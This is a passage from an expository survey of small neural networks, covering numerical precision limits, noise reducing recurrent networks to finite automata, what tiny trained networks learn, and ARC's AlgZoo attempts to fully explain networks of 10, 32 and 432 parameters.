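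### Large parameters or precise ones

A long parameter can be a huge number, or a small one with many digits after the binary point. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, prove results about the size of the numbers. For a fixed-size network, if the activation function satisfies a Hölder condition on the whole line, the largest weight or bias T must satisfy

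log T ≥ c · ε^(−d/α)

for some positive constant c, even if only the average error has to be small. With such an activation function, a tiny change in the parameters changes the output only slightly, so digits far after the binary point can't carry the information. The parameters have to be large instead. Li and colleagues also construct a network with six hidden layers and at most 8d + 27 nonzero parameters whose largest parameter has no more than this order of size.

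A wider network can reach the same error with smaller weights. At a fixed depth, with width N and weights no larger than T, the best average error is of the order of (N² log(eNT))^(−α/d). If the unknown constant factor were 1, reaching an error of 1/128 with two inputs (d = 2) and α = 1 would require weights up to about 5 at width 50, but up to about 5 × 10⁶⁹ at width 10.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't cover discontinuous activation functions such as their own, which could use long fractions. Their count of bits covers both cases.

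Parameters given by an explicit formula can still need many digits. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* builds a five-layer network with the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a single whole number can have any chosen remainders when divided by several numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. For four cells and eight possible heights, the divisors in the paper's size bound are 193, 385, 577 and 769. Their product has 35 binary digits, while storing the four heights as base-8 digits takes only 12. For K cells, the number of digits in this bound grows faster than K².

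### Running out of digits over time

The tent network's parameters have few digits, but its state loses a binary digit at every step. If the last 1 in the starting value is in position L after the binary point, the state reaches 1/2 after L − 1 steps. It then goes to 1, then to 0, and stays there.

Shujun Li (2018) proves in *When Chaos Meets Computers* that this happens to every nonzero starting value in binary floating-point arithmetic. In double precision it takes about 54 steps on average, and 1,000 random starting values averaged 54.03. The smallest positive number takes the longest, 1,075 steps. It happens at all because the starting value has finitely many digits. There are no rounding errors along the way, because doubling a binary number is exact.

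Starting from 0.3, the exact tent map ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.8. A computer cannot store 0.3 exactly, and the nearest double is off by about 10⁻¹⁷. This error doubles at each step and becomes visible after about 50 steps. At step 55, the computed state is 0. Cook's *Adding a tiny trap to stop chaos* lists the values that follow π − 3. The last four are 0.75, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the 0 is the 49th value.

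So a correct analysis of the ideal network can be wrong about the program that runs it. For example, the tent map's long-run average is 1/2, but it drops to 0 on a binary computer. A related rule multiplies a number by β and keeps only the fractional part. Simulations of this rule have long been known to break down for β = 2, and Physics World reports that they also fail for other even values of β.

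Wang's two-neuron network doesn't collapse in this way, because its calculations need rounding, which keeps supplying new last digits. These differ from the digits of the exact calculation. With an exponent of 0.4, an error in the 53rd binary digit takes about 90 steps to reach the first. The computed network has only finitely many states, so without input it must eventually repeat itself.

### Noise reduces a network to a finite automaton

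A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads symbols one at a time. With two states, it can tell whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s. No finite automaton can tell whether a sequence consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, because it would have to count without limit. The sets of sequences that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages.

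On a computer, every recurrent network is a finite automaton. Two neurons with 32-bit outputs, for example, have at most 2⁶⁴ states. Noise has a similar effect even if the numbers have unlimited digits. Suppose noise changes an encoded stack's value by up to 0.001. The sixth symbol from the top changes that value by only 2/4⁶, or about 0.0005, so the network can no longer read it reliably. Popping doesn't help, because it multiplies the error by four as well as the symbol's contribution.

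Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, prove that a noisy network can recognise only regular languages, under these conditions:

- The network's state stays within a bounded region.
- After each step, noise moves the state to a random point, with a probability density that depends only on where the state would have gone without noise.
- The region can be divided into finitely many parts on which this density varies gradually, with the same limit on its variation wherever the state would have gone.
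- On every sequence, the network's answer is correct with a probability of at least 1/2 + ρ, for some fixed ρ above 0.

The noise can be arbitrarily weak, and the network can have any real parameters and unlimited time.

The proof tracks the probability distribution of the state instead of the state itself. Because the noise smooths each distribution, every distribution that can arise is close to one of a finite set. If two beginnings of a sequence lead to nearly the same distribution, adding the same continuation to both can't move the distributions further apart. The probabilities of a "yes" are then nearly equal, so one can't be above 1/2 + ρ while the other is below 1/2 − ρ. The network must therefore give the same answer for both beginnings whenever the same continuation follows. This sorts all beginnings into finitely many groups, which gives a finite automaton.

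Casey had already claimed this in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) for a narrower case, in which noise moves the state by no more than a fixed distance and the network's answer is always right. Maass and Orponen found that his proof wrongly assumed that a closed and bounded set can't contain infinitely many separate regions. The interval from 0 to 1, for example, contains the separate intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6, and so on without end. Casey acknowledged that the proof was faulty and gave a new one in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

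If the noise is weak and bounded, recurrent networks can still do everything finite automata can. Maass and Orponen show that every regular language over two symbols has a recurrent network that recognises it without error as long as the noise stays below a certain size.

Noise that can move any state anywhere, such as Gaussian noise, removes more. Siegelmann's *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* credits Maass and Sontag with showing that Gaussian-like noise leaves only definite languages, in which a fixed number of final symbols decides the answer. A network with such noise therefore can't check for an even number of 1s in sequences of unlimited length. If noise flips the stored answer with a probability of 0.001 per step, the answer is right 57% of the time after 1,000 steps and barely more than half the time after 5,000.

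How far noise moves a state is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Maass and Orponen compare noise that sends an output x to somewhere very near −x with noise that keeps it within a somewhat wider neighbourhood of x. The first kind moves x much further but appears less harmful, because a later neuron can reverse the sign change.

Noise also makes the VC dimension finite. For sigmoidal feedforward networks under the same kind of noise, Maass and Orponen find a very large upper limit that doesn't depend on the layers after the first hidden layer. The limit for recurrent networks that receive their whole input at once is also very large, but it doesn't depend on how long they run.

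A network that has adapted to noise can be easier to explain. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), noise during training pushed the neurons towards the flat ends of their activation function. Their states formed separate clusters, and each input symbol moved the network from one cluster to another, so the clusters and moves could be read as a finite automaton. The networks stayed accurate on sequences several orders of magnitude longer than those in training and recovered from small disturbances.

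### What 64-bit numbers leave

Double precision affects the unlimited results very unequally:

| With unlimited digits | With one 64-bit number for each parameter or state |
|---|---|
| Boué's formula fits any list | Room for six samples of 8 bits |
| One neuron follows the curve 4x/(4 + x²) to any accuracy | With Guliyev and Ismailov's 2017 biases, an error bound of 0.35 at best |
| Three neurons approximate any surface | Even ½ sin(πx₁) cos(πx₂) at a tolerance of 1/2 needs an integer of 462 binary digits |
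| A stack in one neuron holds any number of symbols | Room for 26 symbols |
| 100 tent layers draw about 10³⁰ pieces | Nearly every input gives 0 |
| Ten tent layers draw 1,024 pieces | All 1,024 pieces remain |

The one-neuron network fails because its next bias, for an error bound of 0.10, is about 4.7 × 10³⁴. Neighbouring doubles of that size are about 9 × 10¹⁸ apart, so adding an input between −1 and 1 leaves the sum unchanged, and the output is the same for every x. Software that stores numbers with more digits, such as Cheng and colleagues used, restores these results until memory runs out, but ordinary training uses fixed-length number formats.

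The ten-layer tent network needs almost no precision in its parameters. Its 61 parameters take only five different values: −4, −1/2, 0, 1 and 2. Each parameter therefore needs only three bits, and the whole network fits into 183 bits. Quantisation, which rounds a network's parameters to a few possible values, therefore still allows a complicated output, provided the complexity comes from repetition and not from digits stored in the parameters.

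Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024) study what quantised ReLU networks can do in general. For functions of limited steepness, they distinguish three regimes, in which the weights have too few bits, too many or a suitable number. With a suitable number, the networks use memory as efficiently as possible, and deep networks have an advantage over shallow ones in doing so. Schenkel and Bölcskei also show how to convert a network with high-precision weights into a deeper one that computes the same function with lower-precision weights.

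A single weight shows how this can work. Multiplying a positive input x by 11/16, which is 0.1011 in binary, normally takes a weight with four binary digits. Four layers can do it with weights of 0, 1/2 and 1. Each layer passes x along unchanged and updates a running total, adding x if the next digit, read from the right, is 1, and then halving the result. Each digit of the original weight thus becomes a connection that is either present or absent. The total goes from 0 to 0.5x, 0.75x, 0.375x and finally 0.6875x, which is 11/16 of x.

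## What small networks learn when they are trained

Nearly all the small networks described so far had weights that someone calculated. Trained networks with a few units mostly behave much more simply, although an early example came close to one of the hand-built designs.

### Two units that learned to count

In 1999 Paul Rodriguez, Janet Wiles and Jeffrey Elman published *A Recurrent Neural Network that Learns to Count*. They trained networks with two hidden neurons to predict each next letter in strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. The number of a's is unpredictable, but after the first b, a network that has counted the a's can predict the remaining b's and where the string ends. No finite automaton can do this for strings of every length.

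In the networks that succeeded, each *a* moved the state closer to a resting point by a roughly constant factor, and each *b* moved it away from another resting point at a matching rate. Kilian and Siegelmann's hand-built counters work on the same principle, but these networks learned it through ordinary training.

The networks could handle somewhat longer strings than those in training, but not arbitrarily long ones, because the rates at which the distance shrinks and grows never match exactly. Suppose each a halves the distance, each b multiplies it by 1.9 instead of 2, and the network signals the end when the distance is back above 0.7 of its original value. This works for up to six a's. With seven, the distance after seven b's is only 0.95⁷, or 0.698, of its original value, so the signal comes one step late. When the training strings are short, the rates only have to match closely enough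 for those strings. Even perfectly matched rates would fail on a computer, since a 64-bit state runs out of precision after about fifty halvings.

### Imitating chaos with four neurons

Small networks can also become chaotic when trained on chaotic data. Ziwei Li and Sai Ravela trained small feedforward networks on the Lorenz system, three equations for convection in the atmosphere. Its trajectories circle one lobe of a butterfly-shaped attractor and switch to the other at irregular times. According to MIT's *Study: Compact neural networks as natural simulators of chaotic dynamics*, the networks had 3 to 8 neurons in one hidden layer and learned from 20 to 150 pairs of points, each pair giving a position of the system and the next one. Feeding a network's output back in as its next input generates a trajectory.

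The smallest network that learned the Lorenz system had four neurons, and 40 training pairs were enough for it to reproduce both lobes of the attractor. If every neuron and output has a bias, this network has 31 parameters, while the 40 targets contain 120 numbers, so it has little capacity to memorise them. Using 2,000 starting positions, Li and Ravela also found that neighbouring trajectories separate at nearly the same rate in the network as in the Lorenz system. A network with five neurons was trained on data from only one side of the attractor and still produced the other lobe.

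For the Hénon map, which has just two variables, they used two neurons. The map is

x ← 1 − 1.4x² + y

y ← 0.3x

Two neurons can approximate it because it contains only one square, which the sum of their outputs can supply, as in Yarotsky's construction. Adding a much smaller multiple of y to both inputs brings y into the sum. The difference between the outputs is nearly proportional to x, as the second equation requires.

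The Lorenz equations contain two products, xy and xz, and each can be written as a difference of two squares. This suggests four neurons, one for each square, although the exact map over a finite time step also contains higher powers. Ravela says that the governing equations predict the minimum number of neurons. In the trained Hénon network, he and Li could follow how the network rotated, stretched and folded the state.

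These networks are small because the equations are short. Ravela also points out that the data had no noise, unlike measurements of most real systems.

### Mostly linear networks

A recurrent network with many ReLU units can be hard to analyse even when it imitates a simple system, because M units can give as many as 2ᴹ regions with different linear formulas. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, therefore apply ReLU to only P of the M units and leave the others linear:

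zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + W Φ(zₜ) + h

Here z is the state, h is a list of biases, and Φ applies ReLU to the last P entries. A network with ten units, two of them ReLUs, has at most four regions, compared with up to 1,024 if all ten were ReLUs. The linear units can still store information about unobserved variables.

During training, Brenner and colleagues overwrite part of the network's state with the true observations at regular intervals, because errors would otherwise grow too large for gradient descent to be useful. After training, the network runs on its own, and they judge it by the shape of its attractor and the frequencies in its output, since even an excellent model of a chaotic system soon diverges from the exact trajectory.

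A few ReLUs were enough to model the Lorenz system and the Rössler system, another standard example of chaos with three variables. Adding more ReLUs brought little improvement, and extra linear units could not make up for having too few ReLUs. For both systems, training recovered the simplest piecewise-linear description that mathematicians already knew. Brenner and colleagues also obtained compact descriptions of human heart and brain recordings.

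The chaos of such a network can be studied by giving each region a letter, which turns a trajectory into a string. If L and R stand for the left and right halves of the tent map, the cycle 2/9, 4/9, 8/9 becomes LLR, LLR and so on. Brenner and colleagues prove that the string eventually repeats one letter exactly when the state approaches a fixed point, and repeats a longer block exactly when the state approaches a cycle. Otherwise both the string and the trajectory are irregular. The proof assumes that the state stays bounded and that no region has a linear formula with an eigenvalue of size exactly 1.

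### Small enough to suffice, too small to train

The minimum number of ReLUs such a network needs is a separate question from the minimum with which training still works. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, give a short proof of a lower bound on the first. Within one region, the update has the form z → Fz + h, so a fixed point must solve (I − F)z = h, where I is the identity matrix. Apart from special cases, this equation has exactly one solution. Each region therefore contains at most one fixed point, and a network that reproduces Q fixed points needs at least Q regions. Because P ReLUs give at most 2ᴾ regions, P must be at least log₂ Q, rounded up, which is three ReLUs for five fixed points.

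To find out whether training reaches such models, Tamura and Tanaka used chaotic systems with more fixed points than the Lorenz system has. They also used a memory task in which a pulse of 1 or −1 sets a bit that the network must hold until the next pulse. They compared direct training of a small network with a longer route:

1. Train a network with ten ReLUs, list the regions it visits and calculate their fixed points.
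2. Replace ReLUs with linear units one at a time, which merges regions, but reject any replacement that would merge two regions with different fixed points.
3. Retrain the smaller network from the large one's weights, making the chosen ReLUs linear gradually and using the large network's states as a guide.

Each figure comes from 30 random starts:

| Task | Fixed points in the target | Minimal model by direct training | Minimal model by reduction and retraining |
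|---|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system, 4 wings | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| Memory, 2 bits | 9 | 48% | 92% |
| Memory, 3 bits | 27 | 29% | 78% |

The small networks that fail under direct training do have enough capacity, because the same architecture succeeds when training starts from better weights. Qi and colleagues found a similar gap between what feedforward networks can do and what they learn through direct training.

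Minimal models aren't always accurate. The retrained networks put 99% of the fixed points in the right place for three scrolls and 96% for four, but only 81% for five and 22% for the Dadras system. The large Dadras networks had already misplaced many fixed points, and the reduction can preserve only what the large network has learned. The longer route also fails far more often than it succeeds on the two hardest chaotic systems.

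### Two parameters and a stored series

Another model got much smaller because researchers took it apart after training. DynaMix, a network with about 10,000 parameters, continues a time series from a system it has never seen. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, removed or simplified its parts until only two parameters remained. With a further consistency condition, one is enough:

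z ← c′ + α(z − c)

Here c is the point in the given series closest to the current state z, c′ is the point that follows c in that series, and α is the parameter. Suppose z is 0.52, the closest value in the series is 0.5, and the value after it is 0.8. With α = 0, the model returns 0.8, which copies the series. With α = 1.5, it returns 0.83, so the difference from the series grows from 0.02 to 0.03.

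Hemmer and colleagues prove that copying always ends in a cycle. If α is between 0 and 1, the state never moves further from the stored series, but for some series a value above 1 produces chaos. Whether training produces copying or chaos depends on what it minimises. Training a network to predict the next step often leads to copying, even when the data are chaotic, but choosing the parameters to match the long-run shape of the attractor can recover true chaos.

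Like Boué's formula, this model has few parameters because it relies on stored data. But Hemmer and colleagues keep the data visible as part of the input, so anyone can check which stored point produced a given step.

### Networks that predict choices

Researchers have learned the most about something outside the network from tiny networks that model how animals and people behave. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained a separate network for each subject to predict that subject's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. Most of the networks for animals had one to four gated recurrent units (GRUs).

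In the reversal task, one of two options pays off more often than the other, and the two swap without warning. In the two-stage task, a choice usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and the state determines the chance of a reward. A harder version also changes which choice usually leads to which state. The main results for animals, and the range for humans, were:

| Task | Subjects | Choices recorded | Units needed for the best predictions |
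|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 monkeys | 15,500 | 2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 33,957 | 2 (not significantly worse than the best) |
| Two-stage with changing transitions | 17 mice | 230,237 | 4 |
| Three more complex tasks | 3,889 people | 150–200 trials each | 5–20 |

Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 standard models of animal learning and more than ten models for the human tasks. Some of these models keep a running value for each option and move it towards each new reward, an approach psychologists call model-free reinforcement learning. Others use Bayes' rule to update the probability that an option is currently the better one. On choices left out of training, a network with d units predicted better than every standard model that tracks d quantities, although the improvement was sometimes modest.

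The comparison holds the number of changing quantities fixed, but networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 parameters, while the standard models have 2 to 10. Ji-An and colleagues therefore tested predictions on held-out choices instead of using AIC or BIC, which penalise each parameter. They also simulated animals that followed known strategies. The networks predicted the simulated choices as well as the models that had generated them, and the best network tracked the right number of quantities.

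Because they are so flexible, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the standard models. People complete far fewer trials, so Ji-An and colleagues first trained a larger network on many subjects and then trained a small network to imitate its predictions for one person. In a test on one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

### Reading a strategy from a graph

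A one-unit network's preference between two options is a single number,

L = ln(probability of option 1 / probability of option 2)

At L = 0 the subject is equally likely to pick either option, and at L = 2 it picks option 1 about 88% of the time. A trial in the reversal task has four possible outcomes, because the subject can pick either option and may or may not be rewarded. Plotting the change in L against L for each outcome gives four curves, which together describe everything the network can do.

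A curve crosses zero at the preference that stays the same when the same outcome repeats. A simple learning rule with learning rate α gives a straight line with slope −α, so a bend in the curve means the learning rate depends on the current preference. For one monkey, trials without a reward moved the network towards indifference, whereas a Bayesian model would treat a missing reward for one option as evidence for the other. The curves were also bent, which none of the standard models had predicted.

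With two units, the state is a point in a plane, and arrows can show where each outcome moves it. The arrows for the same monkey showed that when it chose an option and got no reward, that option's value drifted towards the value of the other option. For example, with values of 0.8 and 0.2 and a drift rate of 0.3, an unrewarded choice of the first option would lower its value to 0.62. In standard models, the value drifts towards zero instead.

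Ji-An and colleagues then wrote this rule into a standard model by hand. The new model predicted the choices better than models with drift towards zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is much better evidence for the rule than a plausible reading of the arrows, because it shows that the rule can predict the choices without the network.

### Size, state or task

The one-unit networks are readable mainly because their state is one number and each trial has only a few possible outcomes. Their parameter count matters much less, since another network with the same number of parameters could be impossible to plot. For the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues gave each outcome its own set of nine recurrent parameters, for a total of 36 in the reversal task, which has four outcomes, and 72 in the two-stage task, which has eight.

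The tasks seem to explain why so few units were enough. Ji-An and colleagues expected tasks with two options to involve tracking only a few quantities, and adding units often brought no improvement. They also trained a network of 48 LSTM units to earn as much reward as possible in the two-stage task. It behaved almost exactly like a Bayesian model that tracks one number, apart from small traces of the earlier inputs. A larger network can thus learn an equally simple strategy if the task requires nothing more complex.

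More demanding tasks need more units. The human tasks took 5 to 20. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses an almost-linear network with 100 units, 50 of them ReLUs, for Lorenz-96, a chaotic system observed through 20 variables. The 50 ReLUs allow up to 2⁵⁰ regions, too many to name with letters.

Nothing in these studies suggests that training found a catalogue of curves or a data set packed into one weight. The networks settle, drift, count or imitate the chaos in their data, and only the learned counter depends on ever finer distinctions in its state. This is what one would expect from gradient descent with ordinary activation functions. But the sample is not neutral, since the researchers chose systems with short equations and tasks with few options, often because they hoped to understand the result.

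ARC's *AlgZoo* models are a harder test. They can be just as small, but their inputs are sequences of continuous numbers, so four or eight curves cannot cover them all.

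## Attempts to explain trained networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC published *AlgZoo* in January 2026 as a set of test cases for researchers who hope to understand neural networks completely. It contains recurrent networks and transformers (the architecture behind large language models), trained on four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on one of them, finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, the answer is the third position.

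A programmer could solve this task in a few lines, but nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves it. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It attributes this partly to confusion about what it means to understand a model fully.

### An explanation as an estimate

ARC uses its explanations to estimate a model's performance from its weights, and calls the result a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs. If a model has to choose among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, though a very crude one.

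One of the two ways ARC grades these estimates is to compare their error with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the model, always does at least as well as sampling. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

The other grade is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced in 2024. It measures coincidences in bits. A fair coin landing as predicted counts as one bit, and a match with a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as eleven. The total includes both the coincidences the explanation relies on and those it leaves unexplained.

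ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it returns "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits it relies on | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
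| The AND and OR gates match up too, so one half is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete, because either a statement or its opposite must be true. ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Roughly, training that selects one setting out of 2⁴⁰ applies 40 bits of optimisation.

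By this measure, a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised its data, if no other explanation has a lower total. The digits of Boué's α would be a good explanation if the data had no pattern.

ARC asks for mechanistic estimates rather than proofs. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between a network's parts, even interactions that have nothing to do with the task, so its guarantee gets weaker as these allowances add up. A mechanistic estimate may instead assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out. People reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can turn out to be wrong.

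### Ten parameters: two neurons, two numbers

The smallest of the three networks reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC first rescales the neurons, which doesn't change the answers, so that the input weights become 1 and −1. When the network reads a number x, its neurons then update by

h₁ ← ReLU(x − ph₁ + qh₂)

h₂ ← ReLU(−x + rh₁ − sh₂)

where p and s are positive and at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. The output weights give each position a score. The score of the second position minus that of the first is

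Δ = Bh₂ − Ah₁

with A and B positive. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

Both neurons start at 0. After x₀, one neuron is active: the first if x₀ is positive, the second if it is negative. After x₁, either neuron or both may be active. This divides the plane of possible inputs into six regions, and in each of them Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for two positive numbers a₀ and a₁. Working out the formulas gives their ratio:

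| Sign of x₀ | Neurons active at the end | a₀/a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | First | p |
| Positive | Both | (Ap + Br)/(A + B) |
| Positive | Second | r |
| Negative | First | q |
| Negative | Both | (Aq + Bs)/(A + B) |
| Negative | Second | s |

A ratio of exactly 1 would make Δ proportional to x₀ − x₁, which always has the right sign. Where only one neuron is active, the ratio can be far from 1 without causing errors, because x₀ is either always larger than x₁ in that region or always smaller. For example, if x₀ is positive and only the first neuron is active, x₁ is larger than x₀, and Δ = A(px₀ − x₁) is negative, as it should be.

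The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the two regions in which both neurons are active. The ratio has to be close to 1 only there, and in the trained network it is off by about 1 part in 2,048.

The network switches its answer along two rays from the origin, each tilted slightly from the line x₀ = x₁, and it is wrong for inputs that fall between the rays and the line. Each ray's slope is off by 1/2,048, which tilts the ray by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two wedges add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so every direction in the plane is equally likely. The probability of an error is the wedges' share of the full circle, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. ARC measured almost the same rate.

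The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 10 bits for the signs of the ten parameters
- 4 bits for whether each of the four weights between the neurons is above or below 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each region with one active neuron
- 22 bits for the two ratios that are within 1 part in 2,048 of 1

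The total is about 40 bits, but four of those bits seem to be counted twice, which would reduce it to about 36. The table shows that the ratio in a region with one active neuron is just one of the weights p, q, r and s.

ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation that went into the model, because training probably had to bring the two critical ratios close to 1. ARC did not measure this amount, and the only firm limit on it is a maximum of 320 bits, the size of the weights in 32-bit format.

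The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network by hand. Set p, q, r and s to 1, let the first position's score be h₁ − h₂ and let the second's be h₂ − h₁. With the inputs −0.7 and 0.4, it runs like this:

1. After reading −0.7, the first neuron is at 0 and the second at 0.7.
2. After reading 0.4, the first neuron is at ReLU(0.4 + 0.7) = 1.1 and the second at ReLU(−0.4 − 0.7) = 0.
3. The scores are 1.1 and −1.1, so the answer is the first position, which holds the smaller number.

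### Thirty-two parameters: four neurons, three numbers

The next network gets 98.5% of sequences right. Its four neurons can each be active or inactive at each of three steps, which gives up to 2¹² combinations, although many may never occur. For this network, ARC no longer accepts checking every region as an explanation. Each check adds surprise, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

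ARC's researchers therefore looked for symmetries, which let one check replace several. In the smaller network, for example, if p equalled s, q equalled r and A equalled B, changing the sign of both inputs would only swap the neurons. The lower half of the table would then repeat the upper half, and three checks would settle all six regions. The task with three numbers has a similar symmetry, because the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one and stays in the middle when all the signs change.

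Trained weights have such symmetries only approximately, so using one reduces the computation but adds an error. The analysis is in two sets of notes listed by ARC, *Symmetric RNNs* by George Robinson and *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models* by Jacob Hilton. Hilton's notes contain two estimates of the accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation.

The claim to understand this network is weaker than the claim for the two-neuron one. The estimates only roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding by surprise accounting, but adds that this is less clear. Its researchers could again build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy. That is good evidence that they understand how four neurons can do the task, but weaker evidence that they understand why the trained weights fail on 1.5% of sequences.

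### 432 parameters: sixteen neurons, ten numbers

The largest of the three networks takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Examining its regions one by one is infeasible, so ARC looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning.

Neurons 2 and 4 (ARC numbers them from 0) receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

h₂ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄)

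h₄ ← ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum up to the previous number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it, or 0. Three more neurons build on this pair:

h₆ ← ReLU(h₂ − x)

h₇ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x)

h₁ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x)

If these updates were exact, the sequence 0.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 would give:

| Number read | h₂ | h₄ | h₂ + h₄ | h₆ | h₇ | h₁ |
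|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Neuron 7 holds the overall maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the number just before the newest out of the maximum, and neuron 1 instead leaves out the one before that. In the last row, neuron 1 has left out the 2.0, so its value is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

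This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. In the last row, h₇ is 1.2 and h₁ is 0.4, so the number that neuron 1 leaves out must be the largest.

The running maximum starts at 0, so negative numbers don't change it. This seldom matters with ten draws from a standard normal distribution, because the second-largest is negative only about 1.1% of the time.

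ARC's researchers extended the idea into a handmade network that computes all ten maxima, each with a different number left out, and is right 99% of the time. It has 22 neurons, six more than the trained network, so the trained network cannot be a copy of it. ARC has matched only a few of the trained neurons to handmade ones.

The five neurons were the easy ones to explain because about 70 of their 85 incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other eleven neurons have many strong connections, so their updates don't reduce to short formulas. The formulas for the five are also approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how far the errors spread. Error spread matters more for neurons that depend on several others.

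Most importantly, this account gives no way to calculate the network's accuracy of 95.3%. Sampling 10,000 runs typically estimates it to within about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes 2,880 multiplications, so the total is about 29 million, a trivial amount for a laptop. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that does as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, and would consider this a major breakthrough.

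### Two readers take up the challenge

Two readers of ARC's post on the forum LessWrong replied with analyses of the 432-parameter network. One fitted a formula to the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the network's previous state. The formula is a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest (counted as 0 if negative), with weights that depend on how many steps ago the largest number arrived. It accounts for 99.2% of the variation in these signals, though only about 95% in some subsets of the data.

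According to the same reader, it was only partly clear how the network's weights produce this pattern. The reader also listed two things that had not been examined: ten of the neurons, and how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is the required output.

The other reader, Martin Keane, simplified the input by setting every number except the largest two to zero. The network was always right on these inputs, and its behaviour was much easier to follow. Keane found that the network's state moves along a spiral with each step, and that the output weights convert the angle it reaches into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, separates sequences in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, so the eleven unexplained neurons can't be dismissed as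 unused.

Another commenter asked Keane to use this to estimate the accuracy, and pointed out that the correlations would have to come from the weights instead of from observation. Keane then noted that if you know which neurons are active at each step, the remaining steps combine into a single linear formula. The formula differs for each pair of positions that the two numbers can occupy, so ten positions require 90 formulas.

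These formulas describe a network that makes no mistakes, because in it the other eight numbers are zero. The real network's 4.7% error rate must come from those eight numbers, and a mechanistic estimate would require calculating how often they make the answer wrong. Neither reader claimed to have done this.

### Better estimates for much larger networks

ARC has since made progress on far larger networks, but with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a feedforward ReLU network over random inputs without running the network.

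The average output of a single ReLU neuron is easy to calculate from its weights. If its two inputs are independent standard normal numbers and its weights are 0.6 and 0.8, its weighted sum is also standard normal, so its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take roughly 340,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.001.

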